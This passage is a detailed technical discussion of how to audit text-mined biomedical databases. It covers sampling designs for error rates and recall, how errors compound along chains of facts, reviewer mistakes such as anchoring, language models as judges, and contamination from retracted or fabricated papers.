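The team can estimate two error rates. One is the share of facts in the database that are wrong, and the other is the chance that a user who looks something up gets a wrong fact. The rate per lookup would be higher if popular facts were less accurate than the rest. When facts have different chances of being selected for review, the team divides the weight of each verdict by that fact's chance of selection. For the rate per lookup, it also multiplies the weight by the number of times users look up the fact.

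Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso (2024) applied a similar approach to DBpedia, a large general knowledge graph, in *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations*. They gave priority to facts that were more useful for later tasks.

A new batch has no record of use. One substitute is the number of relations each concept has, which Martinelli and colleagues suggest for future work. Popularity is also a poor guide to harm. Few people may look up a rare side effect of a new drug, but an error there could be serious, so such facts need a separate group.

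### Research on cheaper audits

Gao and colleagues observed that annotators spend much of their time working out what a fact is about. They estimated that identifying the subject takes 45 seconds and checking the relation takes another 25. Judging several facts about the same subject saves most of the time spent identifying it.

One method selects subjects at random, favoring those with more facts, and then draws a few facts about each. Three to five per subject worked best. Every fact has roughly the same chance of selection, so the average of the subjects' accuracies is an unbiased estimate of the whole graph's accuracy.

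On a graph of facts about films, annotators took 3.53 hours to judge 174 facts about 174 subjects, but only 1.4 hours to judge 178 facts about 24 subjects. Both samples gave a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Judging several facts per subject therefore took 60% less time, but this was one comparison on one graph. When the researchers simulated audits at different confidence levels on three graphs, the time saved was at most about 20%.

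When a graph grows, a team can keep its old verdicts, sample only the new facts and weight the two results by size. This can save up to 80% of the work of starting again, but an unlucky first estimate can distort the results for many updates.

Judging facts in groups makes the estimated error rate less precise, because errors about the same subject tend to occur together. If software gives a protein the wrong identifier, every fact about that protein may be wrong. Marchesin and Silvello therefore divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the average number of facts per subject and *ρ* measures how similar the verdicts within a subject are. With five facts per subject and a *ρ* of 0.2, 400 judgments provide about as much information as 222 independent ones, and the interval for an 8% error rate widens to between 5.1% and 12.3%.

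In *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation*, Marchesin and Silvello (2025) proposed using a *credible interval* instead of a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval, such as Wilson's, comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated audits. A 95% credible interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate, given the sample and some starting assumptions, which is the meaning most people expect. The researchers report that their version reduced annotation effort by up to 47% when the estimate had to be highly precise.

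The starting assumptions can include earlier results. In one test on DBpedia facts, the researchers supposed that an analyst already knew the accuracy of two similar graphs, 80% and 90%. The average number of judgments fell from 222 to 63. Both assumptions were close to the true accuracy of 85%, and each carried as much weight as 100 real judgments, more than the sample. A team that had just switched to a new extraction program would be unwise to rely on the accuracy of the old one.

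Language models can also make an audit cheaper without replacing the reviewers. In *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026) had several models vote on whether each fact was true. They used the votes only to sort subjects into groups of similar expected accuracy, and people judged a sample from every group. Inaccurate votes make the groups less useful but don't bias the result. Costs fell by 11% to 54% compared with existing methods. When the models estimated accuracy directly, they were off by as much as 45%.

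For very large graphs, the models voted on only 0.25% of the facts, and the researchers trained a smaller model to predict their votes on the rest. The models voted without looking anything up, so the method may help less with findings too recent to be in their training data.

Most of these tests used general facts about films, sport or famous people. Marchesin and Silvello's 2024 tests did include DisGeNET, a collection of nearly three million links between genes and diseases, but they generated artificial verdicts for it because expert review would have cost too much.

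In a rare biomedical test with real experts, Martinelli and colleagues grouped links by the name in the text, so that reviewers saw repeated mentions of the same name one after another. A judgment took 13 seconds when the name stayed the same and 25 seconds when it changed. The experts judged 2,749 of 11,184 links in 13 hours and 17 minutes. The researchers estimate that grouping saved about 29% of the nearly 19 hours the same links would have taken in random order.

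That comparison holds the number of links fixed. By the sample-size formula above, about 120 links drawn at random would have given a 5-point margin for the overall rate, and checking them at 25 seconds each would have taken less than an hour. It isn't clear why the grouped design needed so many more. The larger sample also gave a separate estimate for each type of name, but with wide margins.

Judging 400 facts at three minutes each takes 20 hours, so even a method that halved the work would save only 10 hours on a single audit. A small team can reasonably use a simple random sample and Wilson's formula. The more elaborate methods make most sense for teams that audit often or need very narrow margins of error.

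### How errors add up along a chain of facts

Many queries join several facts. Someone looking for a new use for a drug might ask which proteins it affects, which diseases involve those proteins and which symptoms those diseases cause. The answer is reliable only if every link is correct. If each link has a precision of 0.90 and errors are independent, the precision of the chain is:

- Two links: 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81
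- Three links: 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.73
- Five links: 0.90⁵ ≈ 0.59

Working backwards, a team that wanted three-link chains to be 90% correct would need a precision of about 0.965 for each link.

Punyala and colleagues wanted to help drug safety researchers recognise when a reported "side effect" is really a symptom of the disease being treated. They built chains linking each drug to the diseases it treats, and each disease to its symptoms. A physician judged 100 random chains and accepted one only if both links were correct. Precision was 58% for the chains, compared with 57% for the text-mined disease–symptom pairs alone.

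Adding a second link didn't lower precision because the chains also included the much more accurate MedlinePlus pairs, which made their disease–symptom links better on average than the text-mined ones. Of the 42 wrong chains, 7 had only a wrong drug link, 29 had only a wrong symptom link and 6 had both. In this sample, 87% of the drug links and 65% of the symptom links were correct. Multiplying the two gives 57%, close to the observed 58%, so treating errors in the two links as independent was a good assumption here.

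The 58% is uncertain because it rests on one physician's judgment of 100 chains. The Wilson interval for the error rate is 33% to 52%. Joining the facts produced 149,164 chains, so between 49,000 and 77,000 of them are probably wrong.

Errors in the links of a chain won't always be independent. If software gives a protein the wrong identifier, the links on both sides of it may be wrong together, and fewer chains will be affected than the multiplication suggests. But someone who searches for surprising connections may pick out errors, since a false link can look like a discovery. A team can avoid guessing by judging a sample of the chains that users' queries return.

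A reviewer should also judge the conclusion drawn from a chain of two links, because it can be wrong even when both links are correct. For example, a drug may treat a disease without relieving every symptom of it.

### Estimating what the software missed

A sample of accepted facts can't reveal recall, because it contains nothing that the software overlooked. To estimate recall, reviewers have to read a random sample of papers in full, write down every fact that belongs in the database and then count how many the software found. They shouldn't see the software's output first, or they may overlook the same facts.

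Suppose reviewers find 200 facts in 50 papers and the database contains 130 of them. Recall is 65%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 58% to 71%. The true uncertainty is greater, because the interval assumes that each fact is missed independently, while a program that can't read one paper's tables may miss every fact in them.

The sample must include papers from which the software extracted nothing, since those may hold many of the missed facts. This can make the work slow because relevant papers may be rare. In Poux and colleagues' random sample of PubMed, only 19 of 500 articles had information relevant to UniProt, so finding 50 relevant papers would mean screening about 1,300. A team can screen fewer papers by stratifying the sample, taking more from journals that often contain relevant facts and fewer from the rest.

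It is quicker to sample the candidates that the software rejected, but even a low error rate among them can mean that it missed many real interactions. DeepDive accepted 12,390 of about 1.67 million candidate gene pairs. Mallory and colleagues checked 299 of the rejected pairs and found four real interactions, or 1.3%. At that rate, the 1.66 million rejected pairs would include about 22,000 missed interactions. If 62% of the accepted pairs were correct, the program had found about 7,700, so its recall on these candidates would be roughly 26%.

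The estimate is very rough because it is based on only four errors. The Wilson interval for the share of real interactions among the rejected pairs is 0.5% to 3.4%, which puts recall between 12% and 47%. The researchers could have narrowed this range by checking more of the roughly 35,000 pairs that scored between 0.8 and 0.9, just below the threshold, where missed interactions are probably more common.

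Even a large sample of rejected candidates leaves out facts that never became candidates, and a reviewer has to read the papers to find them. DeepDive considered only pairs of recognised human gene symbols in the same sentence, which excluded many of the interactions that curators had recorded. In 54% of the excluded cases the paper used a non-standard symbol, and in 17% it gave only the gene's full name.

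## What human reviewers miss

Reviewers accept some wrong facts and reject some correct ones, so errors remain even in a database where people have checked every entry. These mistakes can also make a batch's error rate inaccurate when it is estimated from a reviewed sample.

### The errors left after review

Suppose software extracts 100,000 facts, of which 20% are wrong. Reviewers check them all, and reject 90% of the wrong facts and, by mistake, 5% of the correct ones:

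- Of 20,000 wrong facts, they reject 18,000 and accept 2,000.
- Of 80,000 correct facts, they reject 4,000 and accept 76,000.

The *residual error rate* is the share of accepted facts that are wrong, here 2,000 of 78,000, or 2.6%. The database is much more accurate than the raw output, but it has lost 4,000 true facts, twice the number of wrong facts accepted.

The share of accepted facts that are wrong depends on the software as well as the reviewers. At the 31% error rate that Ming and colleagues measured on abstracts from 2026, the same reviewers would leave 4.5% of the accepted facts wrong. If the software's error rate stayed at 20% but the reviewers caught only 70% of the wrong facts, that share would be 7.3%.

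The reviewers rejected 22% of the batch, which is not its error rate. Anyone who knows how accurate they are can recover the true rate:

True error rate = (share of all facts rejected − share of correct facts rejected) / (share of wrong facts rejected − share of correct facts rejected)

Here the formula gives (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.20. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

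The correction matters most when a batch is good. In the earlier sample of 400 facts, reviewers rejected 8%, and the interval extended above the 10% limit. If reviewers miss a tenth of the wrong facts and also reject 5% of the correct ones, the corrected error rate is 3.5%, with an interval of 0.8% to 7.2%, and the team could release the batch. If they miss a tenth of the wrong facts but never reject a correct one, the corrected rate is 8.9%.

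A team can measure its reviewers' accuracy by giving them facts with known answers, but a small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If they catch 90 of 100 known errors, the Wilson interval for their catch rate runs from 83% to 94%. In the batch of 100,000, the residual error rate could then be from 1.4% to 4.4%.

### Why reviewers accept wrong facts

A reviewer who sees the software's answer first may start from that answer instead of reading the passage afresh. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. *Automation bias* is the broader tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence.

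*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowd workers anchored on a language model's suggestions when they saw them. The researchers deliberately chose an ambiguous task and note that specialists might be more willing to disagree with the model.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) used a more objective task, in which annotators checked tables of emissions data that AI had filled in. They were 68% accurate when they had to correct the errors they found, and 66% accurate otherwise. That difference is small compared with the roughly one-third of answers that were wrong in both groups. The annotators also showed a weak tendency to leave errors unreported, which saved them work.

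How well the AI did on the first three tables didn't affect how reviewers handled the last seven, so a team shouldn't assume that seeing a few bad proposals will make reviewers more careful. Reviewers' attitudes towards AI did affect how they responded.

Pre-filled answers don't always do harm. Two annotators marked identifying details in 2,100 pathology reports for *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* (2021). They worked faster when software had marked the text first, with little difference in quality. But the researchers had adapted the software to Australian records, and warn that a worse tool could lower quality.

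These studies don't give an effect size for expert curators checking extracted facts, so a database team would have to measure it. *Using Nonexperts for Annotating Pharmacokinetic Drug-Drug Interaction Mentions in Product Labeling* (2016) offers a suitable design. Each participant annotated 52 sections of drug labels without help, 52 with the drug names already marked, and 53 with both names and interactions marked. They then annotated another 48 without help so the researchers could separate the effect of the software from the effect of practice.

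Reviewers probably also miss errors because **errors are rare**. People searching for targets, such as weapons in luggage scans, tend to miss a larger share of them when they are rare. If 2% of facts are wrong and each check takes three minutes, a reviewer will see one error every two and a half hours on average. The findings from scans may not apply to reading sentences, and the ten tables in *Bias in the Loop* were too few to test for fatigue.

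Reviewers also make mistakes because they judge a passage without its paper. The curators who checked GOFlowLLM's output, for example, seldom opened the article. *Curation accuracy of model organism databases* (Keseler, Skrzypek and colleagues, 2014) describes errors that a reviewer could easily miss this way. One paper described enzyme activity in both the soluble and membrane parts of the cell, but identified the soluble protein, Ynk1, in a different section. The curator didn't connect the two and recorded the wrong location. Another curator relied on a confusing summary in the text and missed a figure that showed the actual results. Both curators had access to the whole paper, so a reviewer with only one passage would have been even less likely to get these right.

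It can also be hard to tell from one passage which species was studied or what a name refers to. *Literature-curated protein interaction datasets* (Cusick, Yu and colleagues, 2009) reports that papers often give the species only deep in the text or not at all, and that one database had confused two yeast genes that share the name SWC3.

A reviewer who sees only the software's proposals can't notice what it omitted. In *PGxCorpus, a manually annotated corpus for pharmacogenomics* (2020), software marked names in sentences about how genes affect people's responses to drugs, and annotators then corrected the marks and added missing ones. About 94% of the software's marks were in places where something needed marking, but they covered only 64% of what the annotators finally marked. If the annotators had only accepted or rejected the software's marks, they would have missed more than a third of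 what needed marking.

The same thing would happen in the batch of 100,000. If the software's recall was 65%, the papers contained about 123,000 facts. The reviewed database would hold 76,000 of them, or 62%, and reviewers would never have seen most of the missing ones.

Reviewers who **lack expertise** also miss errors, as the Gene Ontology's experience with AI-written definitions showed. Toro, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)*. Three language models wrote definitions for terms in standard biomedical vocabularies. Ontology editors and curators scored these and the existing human-written definitions from 1 to 5, without knowing which were which.

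Human definitions averaged 4.33 for biological accuracy, and the best model's averaged 4.06. The gap grew with evaluators' confidence in their own judgment, from almost none among the least confident to a clear one among the most confident. Several evaluators said they felt the AI was "gaslighting" them.

Wood and colleagues describe this as a finding about experienced curators, but Toro and colleagues measured confidence, not years of experience. The correlation of 0.973 between confidence and the size of the gap is less impressive than it looks because it compares averages for a handful of confidence levels. Some confident evaluators may have recognised the human-written definitions, which were already in the vocabularies. Even so, the result is a good reason to let reviewers skip facts outside their field. The models date from 2023, and newer ones probably write definitions whose flaws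 are harder to see.

### Ways to catch more errors

**Planted errors** are wrong facts that a team mixes into the reviewers' work to see how many they catch. They should resemble the software's real mistakes, such as a neighbouring gene's identifier, because absurd facts are easy to reject. The team also needs to plant known correct facts to measure how often reviewers reject them. Reviewing a set of 200 facts takes each reviewer about 10 hours at three minutes per fact. Planting errors may also help reviewers stay attentive, because they meet errors more often and know that some are tests. The team has to remove the planted errors before release.

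**Blind second review**, in which neither reviewer sees the other's verdict, can catch more errors. With reviewers as accurate as those in the first example, and mistakes that are independent, the results for 100,000 facts would be:

| Rule | Wrong facts accepted | Correct facts lost | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2.6% |
| Two reviewers must both accept | 200 | 7,800 | 0.3% |
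| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 560 | 580 | 0.7% |

The third rule greatly reduces both kinds of mistake, but it takes about 10,560 hours, compared with 5,000 for a single reviewer. *Is systems pharmacology ready to impact upon therapy development?*, a 2017 study, recommends that curators check each other's work in this way, but says that funding is a constraint.

In practice, reviewers' mistakes are not independent. Suppose half of the 2,000 errors that one reviewer misses involve a wrong identifier that the screen doesn't show. Every reviewer will miss those 1,000, and the residual error rate will stay above 1% whichever rule the team uses. Showing the name of the database entry beside the identifier would help more than adding a reviewer.

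An easier way to reduce anchoring is to hide the software's answer until the reviewer has given one. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this when annotators labelled what a text revealed about its speaker, such as that they were vegetarian. An expert then re-examined the cases where the annotators and the model disagreed. The model had correctly found several examples that the annotators had missed, so the comparison can also reveal reviewers' omissions. For an extracted fact, the reviewer could see the passage and the two names, choose a relation, and only then see the software's choice.

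A language model can also act as the second reviewer. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, from January 2025, 92.4% of the values the model extracted for systematic reviews were correct or satisfactory and 5.2% were completely false. False values were more common when the source paper didn't report the item. A reviewer who can't find the model's value in the source paper should first suspect that the model is wrong.

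Models can help choose which accepted facts people should check again. *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, from September 2025, tested this on CIViC, the database of cancer variants. The researchers turned 1,431 entries into claims, had a language model compare each with passages from its source, and flagged those where the model's verdict was wrong at least once. They then reviewed 90 random entries by hand. The error rate was 28.6% for flagged entries and 3.9% for the others.

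Editors could find an estimated 57% of the errors by reviewing only the flagged entries, which make up 16% of the total. This estimate is based on four errors in 14 flagged entries and three in 76 others, so the true benefit could be much larger or smaller.

Rotation means moving reviewers between tasks or types of relation and changing who works together. It might reduce fatigue and keep partners from developing the same bad habits. It takes little extra work, but the evidence for it is weaker than for blind second review.

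A team that logs rejected proposals can also use the log to check its reviewers, if it records each reviewer's first answer and the final verdict. Reviewers in the first example accept 78% of facts. If one of them accepts 97% of a random sample from the same batch, the team should check how many planted errors that reviewer catches.

### Error rates in curated databases

In 2009, Cusick and colleagues rechecked samples of protein interactions that curators had taken from papers, a kind of data that developers use to test software. They judged 35% of the sampled yeast interactions and 45% of the human ones to be wrong.

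They mostly blamed the difficulty of extracting facts from papers, not careless curators. Common errors in the data on human proteins included the wrong species, the wrong protein and the lack of any experiment showing that the proteins bind. Only 6% of the thale cress interactions were wrong, which they attributed to a smaller research community that uses names more consistently.

Salwinski and colleagues, curators of several of the databases, published a reply. According to Keseler and colleagues, the reply corrected "significant analytical errors" in the original estimates and put the average error rate at 3.8% (22 of 574), with a range of 3% to 9% across databases.

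An earlier check gave a similar figure. In *Comprehensive curation and analysis of global interaction networks in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (2006), the curators re-examined 4,111 of the yeast interactions they had recorded and found errors in about 4%.

Keseler and colleagues checked two other databases, EcoCyc for the bacterium *E. coli* and the Candida Genome Database for a group of yeasts. Scientists from outside each database compared 633 facts with the papers cited for them and reported 21 errors. The databases' curators re-examined these, and the checkers agreed that only 10 were errors. Some of the other 11 were facts the checkers had overlooked in the cited papers. Four more were correct facts with wrong or incomplete citations, which a stricter audit would have counted as errors.

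| Study | Curated facts | Number checked | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cusick and colleagues | Yeast interactions from one paper each | 100 | 35% |
| Cusick and colleagues | Human interactions from one paper each | 160 | 45% |
| Cusick and colleagues | Human interactions from several papers | 188 | 8.5% |
| Cusick and colleagues | Thale cress interactions | 100 | 6% |
| *Comprehensive curation and analysis* | Yeast interactions | 4,111 | about 4% |
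| Keseler and colleagues | Facts in EcoCyc and the Candida database | 633 | 1.6% |
| *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* | CIViC entries, some not yet accepted | 90 | 7.8% |

Some of the variation comes from which facts were checked. Cusick and colleagues drew their yeast sample from interactions that only one paper supported, while the 2006 check covered proteins in a filtered network, whose interactions are probably better established. The human interactions supported by several papers had a much lower error rate because one bad citation doesn't make an interaction wrong if another paper supports it. Still, 38% of those records were wrong when each paper was counted separately.

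Some of the difference in reported error rates probably also comes from how an error is defined, since databases have different rules about what to record. Both sides had a stake in the result. Several members of Cusick's team had built rival datasets from large-scale laboratory tests, which they argued could be better than curated ones. The lower figures come mainly from people who work on curated databases.

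The best estimate of the error rate is a few percent for databases where trained curators cite a paper for each fact, and higher for facts that come from a single paper or involve ambiguous names. Keseler and colleagues' figure of 1.6% is uncertain because it is based on 10 errors and the checkers chose which facts to examine on each gene's page.

Omissions are a larger problem than errors. In 2006, the yeast curators compared their work with three other databases and found that they had missed 5% to 20% of the interactions in the papers they had in common, while the other databases lacked 36% to 50%.

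### Starling's challenge to manual curation

Jones, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self Driving Datasets* that automated extraction can now be more accurate than manual curation. Their system, Starling, starts from a short request such as "find all proteins with reported subcellular localization". AI agents design searches of 22.5 million PubMed articles, decide which details to record, and extract each fact with a supporting passage. A small model trained on GPT-5.4's verdicts discards any record that fails any of five tests, such as whether the passage supports the main value.

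Starling produced about 6.3 million records in six subjects, at roughly a tenth of a cent each. A curator paid $40 an hour who needed 2.3 minutes per fact, as in the Pfizer project, would cost about $1.50. Two leading language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, then graded at least 3,000 of the remaining records in each subject:

| Subject | Records | Rejected by Opus 4.7 | Rejected by GPT-5.4 |
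|---|---|---|---|
| Passage of molecules into the brain | 304,000 | 4.1% | 5.9% |
| Links between genes and diseases | 3,000,000 | 0.9% | 5.7% |
| Lethal doses | 91,000 | 3.9% | 5.7% |
| Absorption of drugs taken by mouth | 163,000 | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| Location of proteins in the cell | 1,790,000 | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| Chemical reactions | 916,000 | 4.7% | 7.8% |

Rejection rates range from 0.6% to 7.8% (7.7% in the paper's abstract). These are very low for automated extraction, but the two models' rates for oral absorption differ by a factor of nine. GPT-5.4's review is also not independent, because the model that filtered the records was trained on GPT-5.4's verdicts, so both may miss the same errors.

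To test the judges, six people graded 50 extractions in each of two subjects, brain passage and lethal doses. On the 20 that everyone graded, the judges agreed with people 95.8% of the time for brain passage and 92.0% for lethal doses, slightly more often than people agreed with one another.

Nearly every extracted record passed. Each person graded 25 records per subject, and people gave only 4 failing verdicts out of 150 in one subject (a 97.3% pass rate) and 9 out of 150 in the other (94.0%). Two graders who each passed 97.3% of records at random would agree 94.7% of the time. The test therefore shows that the judge rarely rejects good records, but hardly measures how many bad ones it catches. If a judge caught only half of the bad records and rejected no good ones, a rejection rate of 5% would mean a true error rate of 10%. A better test would include a few hundred records known to be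 wrong, from all six subjects.

The comparison with manual curation covers four datasets. The researchers looked only at molecules for which Starling had at least three extractions. Where most of these disagreed with the dataset's label, they read the supporting papers and decided which was right:

| Dataset | Disagreements reviewed | Dataset wrong | Starling wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3DB (brain passage) | 316 | 19.7% | 1.8% |
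| BBB_Martins (brain passage) | 138 | 16.5% | 1.7% |
| Bioavailability_Ma (oral absorption) | 34 | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| LD50_Zhu (lethal dose) | 95 | 5.5% | 1.5% |

The percentages are shares of all molecules with three or more extractions. For B3DB, they correspond to 214 and 20 of 1,086 molecules. Some of the mistakes are obvious. For example, BBB_Martins lists levodopa as unable to enter the brain, but the drug treats Parkinson's disease by entering the brain.

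Because the researchers audited only disagreements, they would have missed any molecule that Starling and the dataset both had wrong. Such errors would raise both error rates by the same amount, so they can't explain the difference between the rates, but they would reduce the ratio. If 5% of the 770 B3DB molecules without a disagreement were wrong, the dataset's error rate would be 23.3% and Starling's 5.4%, so the dataset would have about four times as many errors as Starling instead of eleven.

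The requirement of three extractions favours Starling more. Its 1.8% is the error rate of a majority vote, which cancels out isolated mistakes. If each extraction had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a majority of three would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. A user who looks up a molecule with a single extraction doesn't get this protection. The rule also limits the comparison to well-studied molecules, and the audit covers roughly one in seven of the 7,800 or so molecules in B3DB.

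The reviewers also settled disagreements by reading the papers Starling had found. If a dataset's label came from a paper outside Starling's collection, the reviewers might not have seen the evidence for it.

The choice of datasets matters most. All four were compiled to train software that predicts drug properties, and each gives a molecule a single label or value. But a molecule's result can depend on the experiment. Among molecules with more than five extractions on brain passage or lethal dose, a third had at least two different outcomes that each appeared in at least 20% of the molecule's extractions. A dataset with one label per molecule can't represent this variation.

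Jones and colleagues also compared Starling with UniProt and ClinVar, a public archive of genetic variants and their links to disease, but only for size and coverage. Starling's records included 91% of UniProt's human proteins and 42% of the ClinVar entries the researchers looked for. They did not test whether Starling was more accurate than either database. They say Starling records papers' claims without checking them and doesn't meet ClinVar's standard of evidence.

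A judge like Starling's checks whether a record matches its paper, while a curator also checks whether the experiment is good enough to support the claim. The curators' case rests partly on this difference. Wood and colleagues cite a study in which software predicted the functions of 295 *E. coli* enzymes. Experts found that about 30% of the predictions were already in UniProt and that they could clearly refute another 60% from existing papers or biological context. The software worked from protein sequences, not papers, but checking its predictions against a single passage would not have exposed those errors.

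Starling also depends on curated resources, including UniProt and the chemical database ChEBI, to match names to identifiers, so mistakes in those resources can become mistakes in its records. Wood and colleagues expect AI agents to take over more of the curation process under human supervision. The two groups disagree more about whether people can stop checking individual facts than about whether to use automation.

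Jones and colleagues make a strong case about compiled datasets like B3DB. Anyone who trains a model on one should check its labels against the literature, and Starling is an inexpensive way to do so. They haven't shown that automated extraction is more accurate than databases such as EcoCyc, where trained curators cite a paper for each fact. Error rates of 1.6% to 4% in such databases overlap with the 0.6% to 7.8% that language models rejected in Starling, and the two ranges come from different kinds of judge.

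Experts could compare the two sources directly with fairly little work, by judging random facts from both against the full papers without knowing which source each fact came from. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1.6% and 4%, they would need to judge about 740 facts from each source, which would take about 74 hours in total at three minutes per fact.

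## Wrong, retracted and outdated papers

Software can accurately extract a false claim from a paper. A reviewer who compares the claim with its evidence passage will accept it, because the two agree. In *Diseases 2.0*, Grissa, Junge and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this problem in their own text-mined database of links between genes and diseases.

### An impossible number in an abstract

In a 2020 preprint on drug candidates for COVID-19, Zhang and colleagues compared five methods of predicting missing links in a knowledge graph, partly by *mean rank*. Each method scored a true relation alongside many false ones, and the true relation's rank was 1 plus the number of false ones that scored higher. They report the best method's mean rank as 9.223 in the results table but 0.923 in the abstract, which must be an error because no rank can be below 1.

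A true relation that beats all the false ones has a rank of 1, so no average of ranks can be below 1. The table also shows that the best method ranked the true relation first in 41.7% of cases, in the top three in 58.5% and in the top ten in 69.9%. Even if every relation had the best rank that these shares allow, the mean would be:

0.417 × 1 + 0.168 × 2 + 0.114 × 4 + 0.301 × 11 ≈ 4.5

The figure could therefore be 9.223 but not 0.923. Zhang and colleagues still give 0.923 in the abstract of the journal version, published in March 2021.

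Software that collects results from abstracts would store the impossible value, and a reviewer would find the same number in the evidence passage. A rule that rejects any mean rank below 1 would catch it, just as a rule can catch a percentage of patients above 100, but no such rule would have caught a misprint of 8.223. Builders could extract numbers from both the abstract and the tables and send any mismatch to a reviewer. This misprint probably did no harm, but a similar one in a drug dose could.

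### Preprints that change

A *preprint* is a version of a paper that researchers post before peer review and may later revise. Zhang and colleagues highlighted five new drug candidates in the abstract of their preprint, including pyrrolidine dithiocarbamate and butylated hydroxytoluene. In the journal's abstract, they replaced those two with metoclopramide and oxymatrine. A database built from the preprint would give the first two a prominence that the researchers later withdrew, though the change doesn't show that the drugs were bad candidates.

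A builder can deal with this by recording which version the software processed and running the extraction again when a new one appears. Europe PMC's Article Status Monitor tracks whether a preprint has a new version, has been peer reviewed or has been withdrawn, and whether a journal has published or retracted the final article. Curators can look up an article on a web form, or their software can query the service automatically. Wood and colleagues report that the GWAS Catalog, a database of links between genetic variants and traits, uses the monitor to time its releases. The Catalog holds back summary statistics linked to a preprint until a peer-reviewed journal has published the paper.

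### Retracted papers used as evidence

Journals retract papers for serious error or misconduct, among other reasons. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) counted 62,735 retracted papers in the October 2026 copy of Retraction Watch, a database of retractions. Of these, 13,210 had their first retraction notice in 2023, more than in any earlier year.

Some of these papers support facts in biomedical databases. *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026* (Ragueneau, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for them in Reactome, a curated database of reactions in human cells. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* (Zhu, Jia and Leung, 2024) reports counts for two microRNA databases.

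| Database | Articles cited | Retracted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactome | 39,806 | 62 | 0.16% |
| miRTarBase | 8,660 | 116 | 1.3% |
| Human MicroRNA Disease Database | 19,281 | 251 | 1.3% |

In the two microRNA databases, the retracted articles counted as evidence like any other articles. Reactome's share of retracted articles was about eight times lower. Ragueneau and colleagues suggest that this is because their curators cite a small set of authoritative papers, have outside experts check the result, and use at least two independent sources where they can. The subject probably matters too, since microRNA research has an unusually high number of retractions.

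Even 62 papers created a fair amount of work for Reactome's curators, who judged 51 of them unusable and re-examined 90 reactions. They removed 18 of the reactions, revised 66 and left 6 unchanged. They also revised 108 of the 129 written descriptions they examined.

A curator needs to read the retraction notice before deleting facts extracted from a retracted paper, because a retraction doesn't always mean that the finding is false. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked at the stated reasons for about 12,700 retractions, some of which had more than one. Errors or unreliable results were cited in 27%, plagiarism in 11% and duplicate publication in 10%. A plagiarised finding may well be true, although the copy adds no independent evidence for it.

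Software may also extract a retracted finding from an unretracted paper that repeats it as background. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors*, from August 2026, reports that 462 of 515 retracted papers on these tumours (90%) were still cited after retraction. Zhu and colleagues examined 478 post-retraction citations of microRNA papers and found that only 19 (4%) mentioned the retraction.

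Reviews are a particular risk because they look authoritative. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (2025) identified 847 systematic reviews whose meta-analyses included retracted trials. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* (2025) found 512 reviews in the life sciences that cited fraudulent articles that journals had since retracted. A database team can check a review's reference list against Retraction Watch before accepting facts from it.

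A review that cites dubious papers can be corrected. In 2025, Neve and colleagues published a *Correction* to their 2018 review of an RNA molecule in bowel cancer. They removed 32 dubious references out of 353, and the overall conclusion did not change.

Language models may also have been trained on retracted papers. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 of them. In a sample, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection. These figures need some caution because an AI model did the reading for the study. Gracia also didn't test whether models repeat the retracted findings. Still, a builder who uses a language model to check facts shouldn't assume that its training data mentioned a retraction. It is safer to look up the paper's status and put it in the prompt.

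### Fabricated papers

*Paper mills* are businesses that produce fake research papers and sell places in the list of authors. Mohasel Arjomandi found that retractions linked to paper mills rose from 246 in 2020 to 6,782 in 2023.

Fake papers are concentrated in subjects that matter to medical databases. *The landscape of biomedical research* (2024) mapped papers by the similarity of their abstracts. Retracted papers clustered in research on cancer drugs, marker genes and microRNA, and made up 11.8% of the papers in one small area of the map. The study suggests that the other papers in that area may need investigation, because their abstracts resemble those from paper mills. Many retracted papers have abstracts that don't mention the retraction, so software that processes only the text can't identify them.

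*Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations* (2022) describes a common formula for fake papers, in which the paper reports the effects of suppressing one gene in cancer cells. Software can probably process formulaic sentences easily, so it may extract clearer claims from a fake paper than from a real study.

In some of these papers, the reagent that supposedly suppressed the gene would have acted on a different one, so the experiment as described could not have shown what the paper claims. *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences* (2022) reports a search for such mismatches in 7,399 articles from the journal *Gene*. Software flagged 742, and people confirmed that 128 (1.7% of the total) contained at least one wrongly identified sequence. Some of these may be honest mistakes, but a database still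 has no good reason to rely on the affected results. A curator who sees only the evidence passage would miss the problem, because the sequences are usually in the methods section.

Databases don't have to wait for a retraction. Grissa and colleagues excluded 826 suspected paper-mill publications from the texts they mined.

Mohasel Arjomandi tested whether citations to retracted work can help find other fake papers. The study covered 10.5 million biomedical papers, used only citations and retractions known by January 2024, and then checked which papers journals had retracted by October 2026. Within the same journal and year, papers that cited a retracted paper had about three times the odds of later retraction. But 84% of the papers later retracted had cited no retracted work, and journals retracted only nine of the 1,000 papers that had cited the most retracted work. A citation to retracted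 work therefore justifies rechecking a paper but is a poor reason to exclude it.

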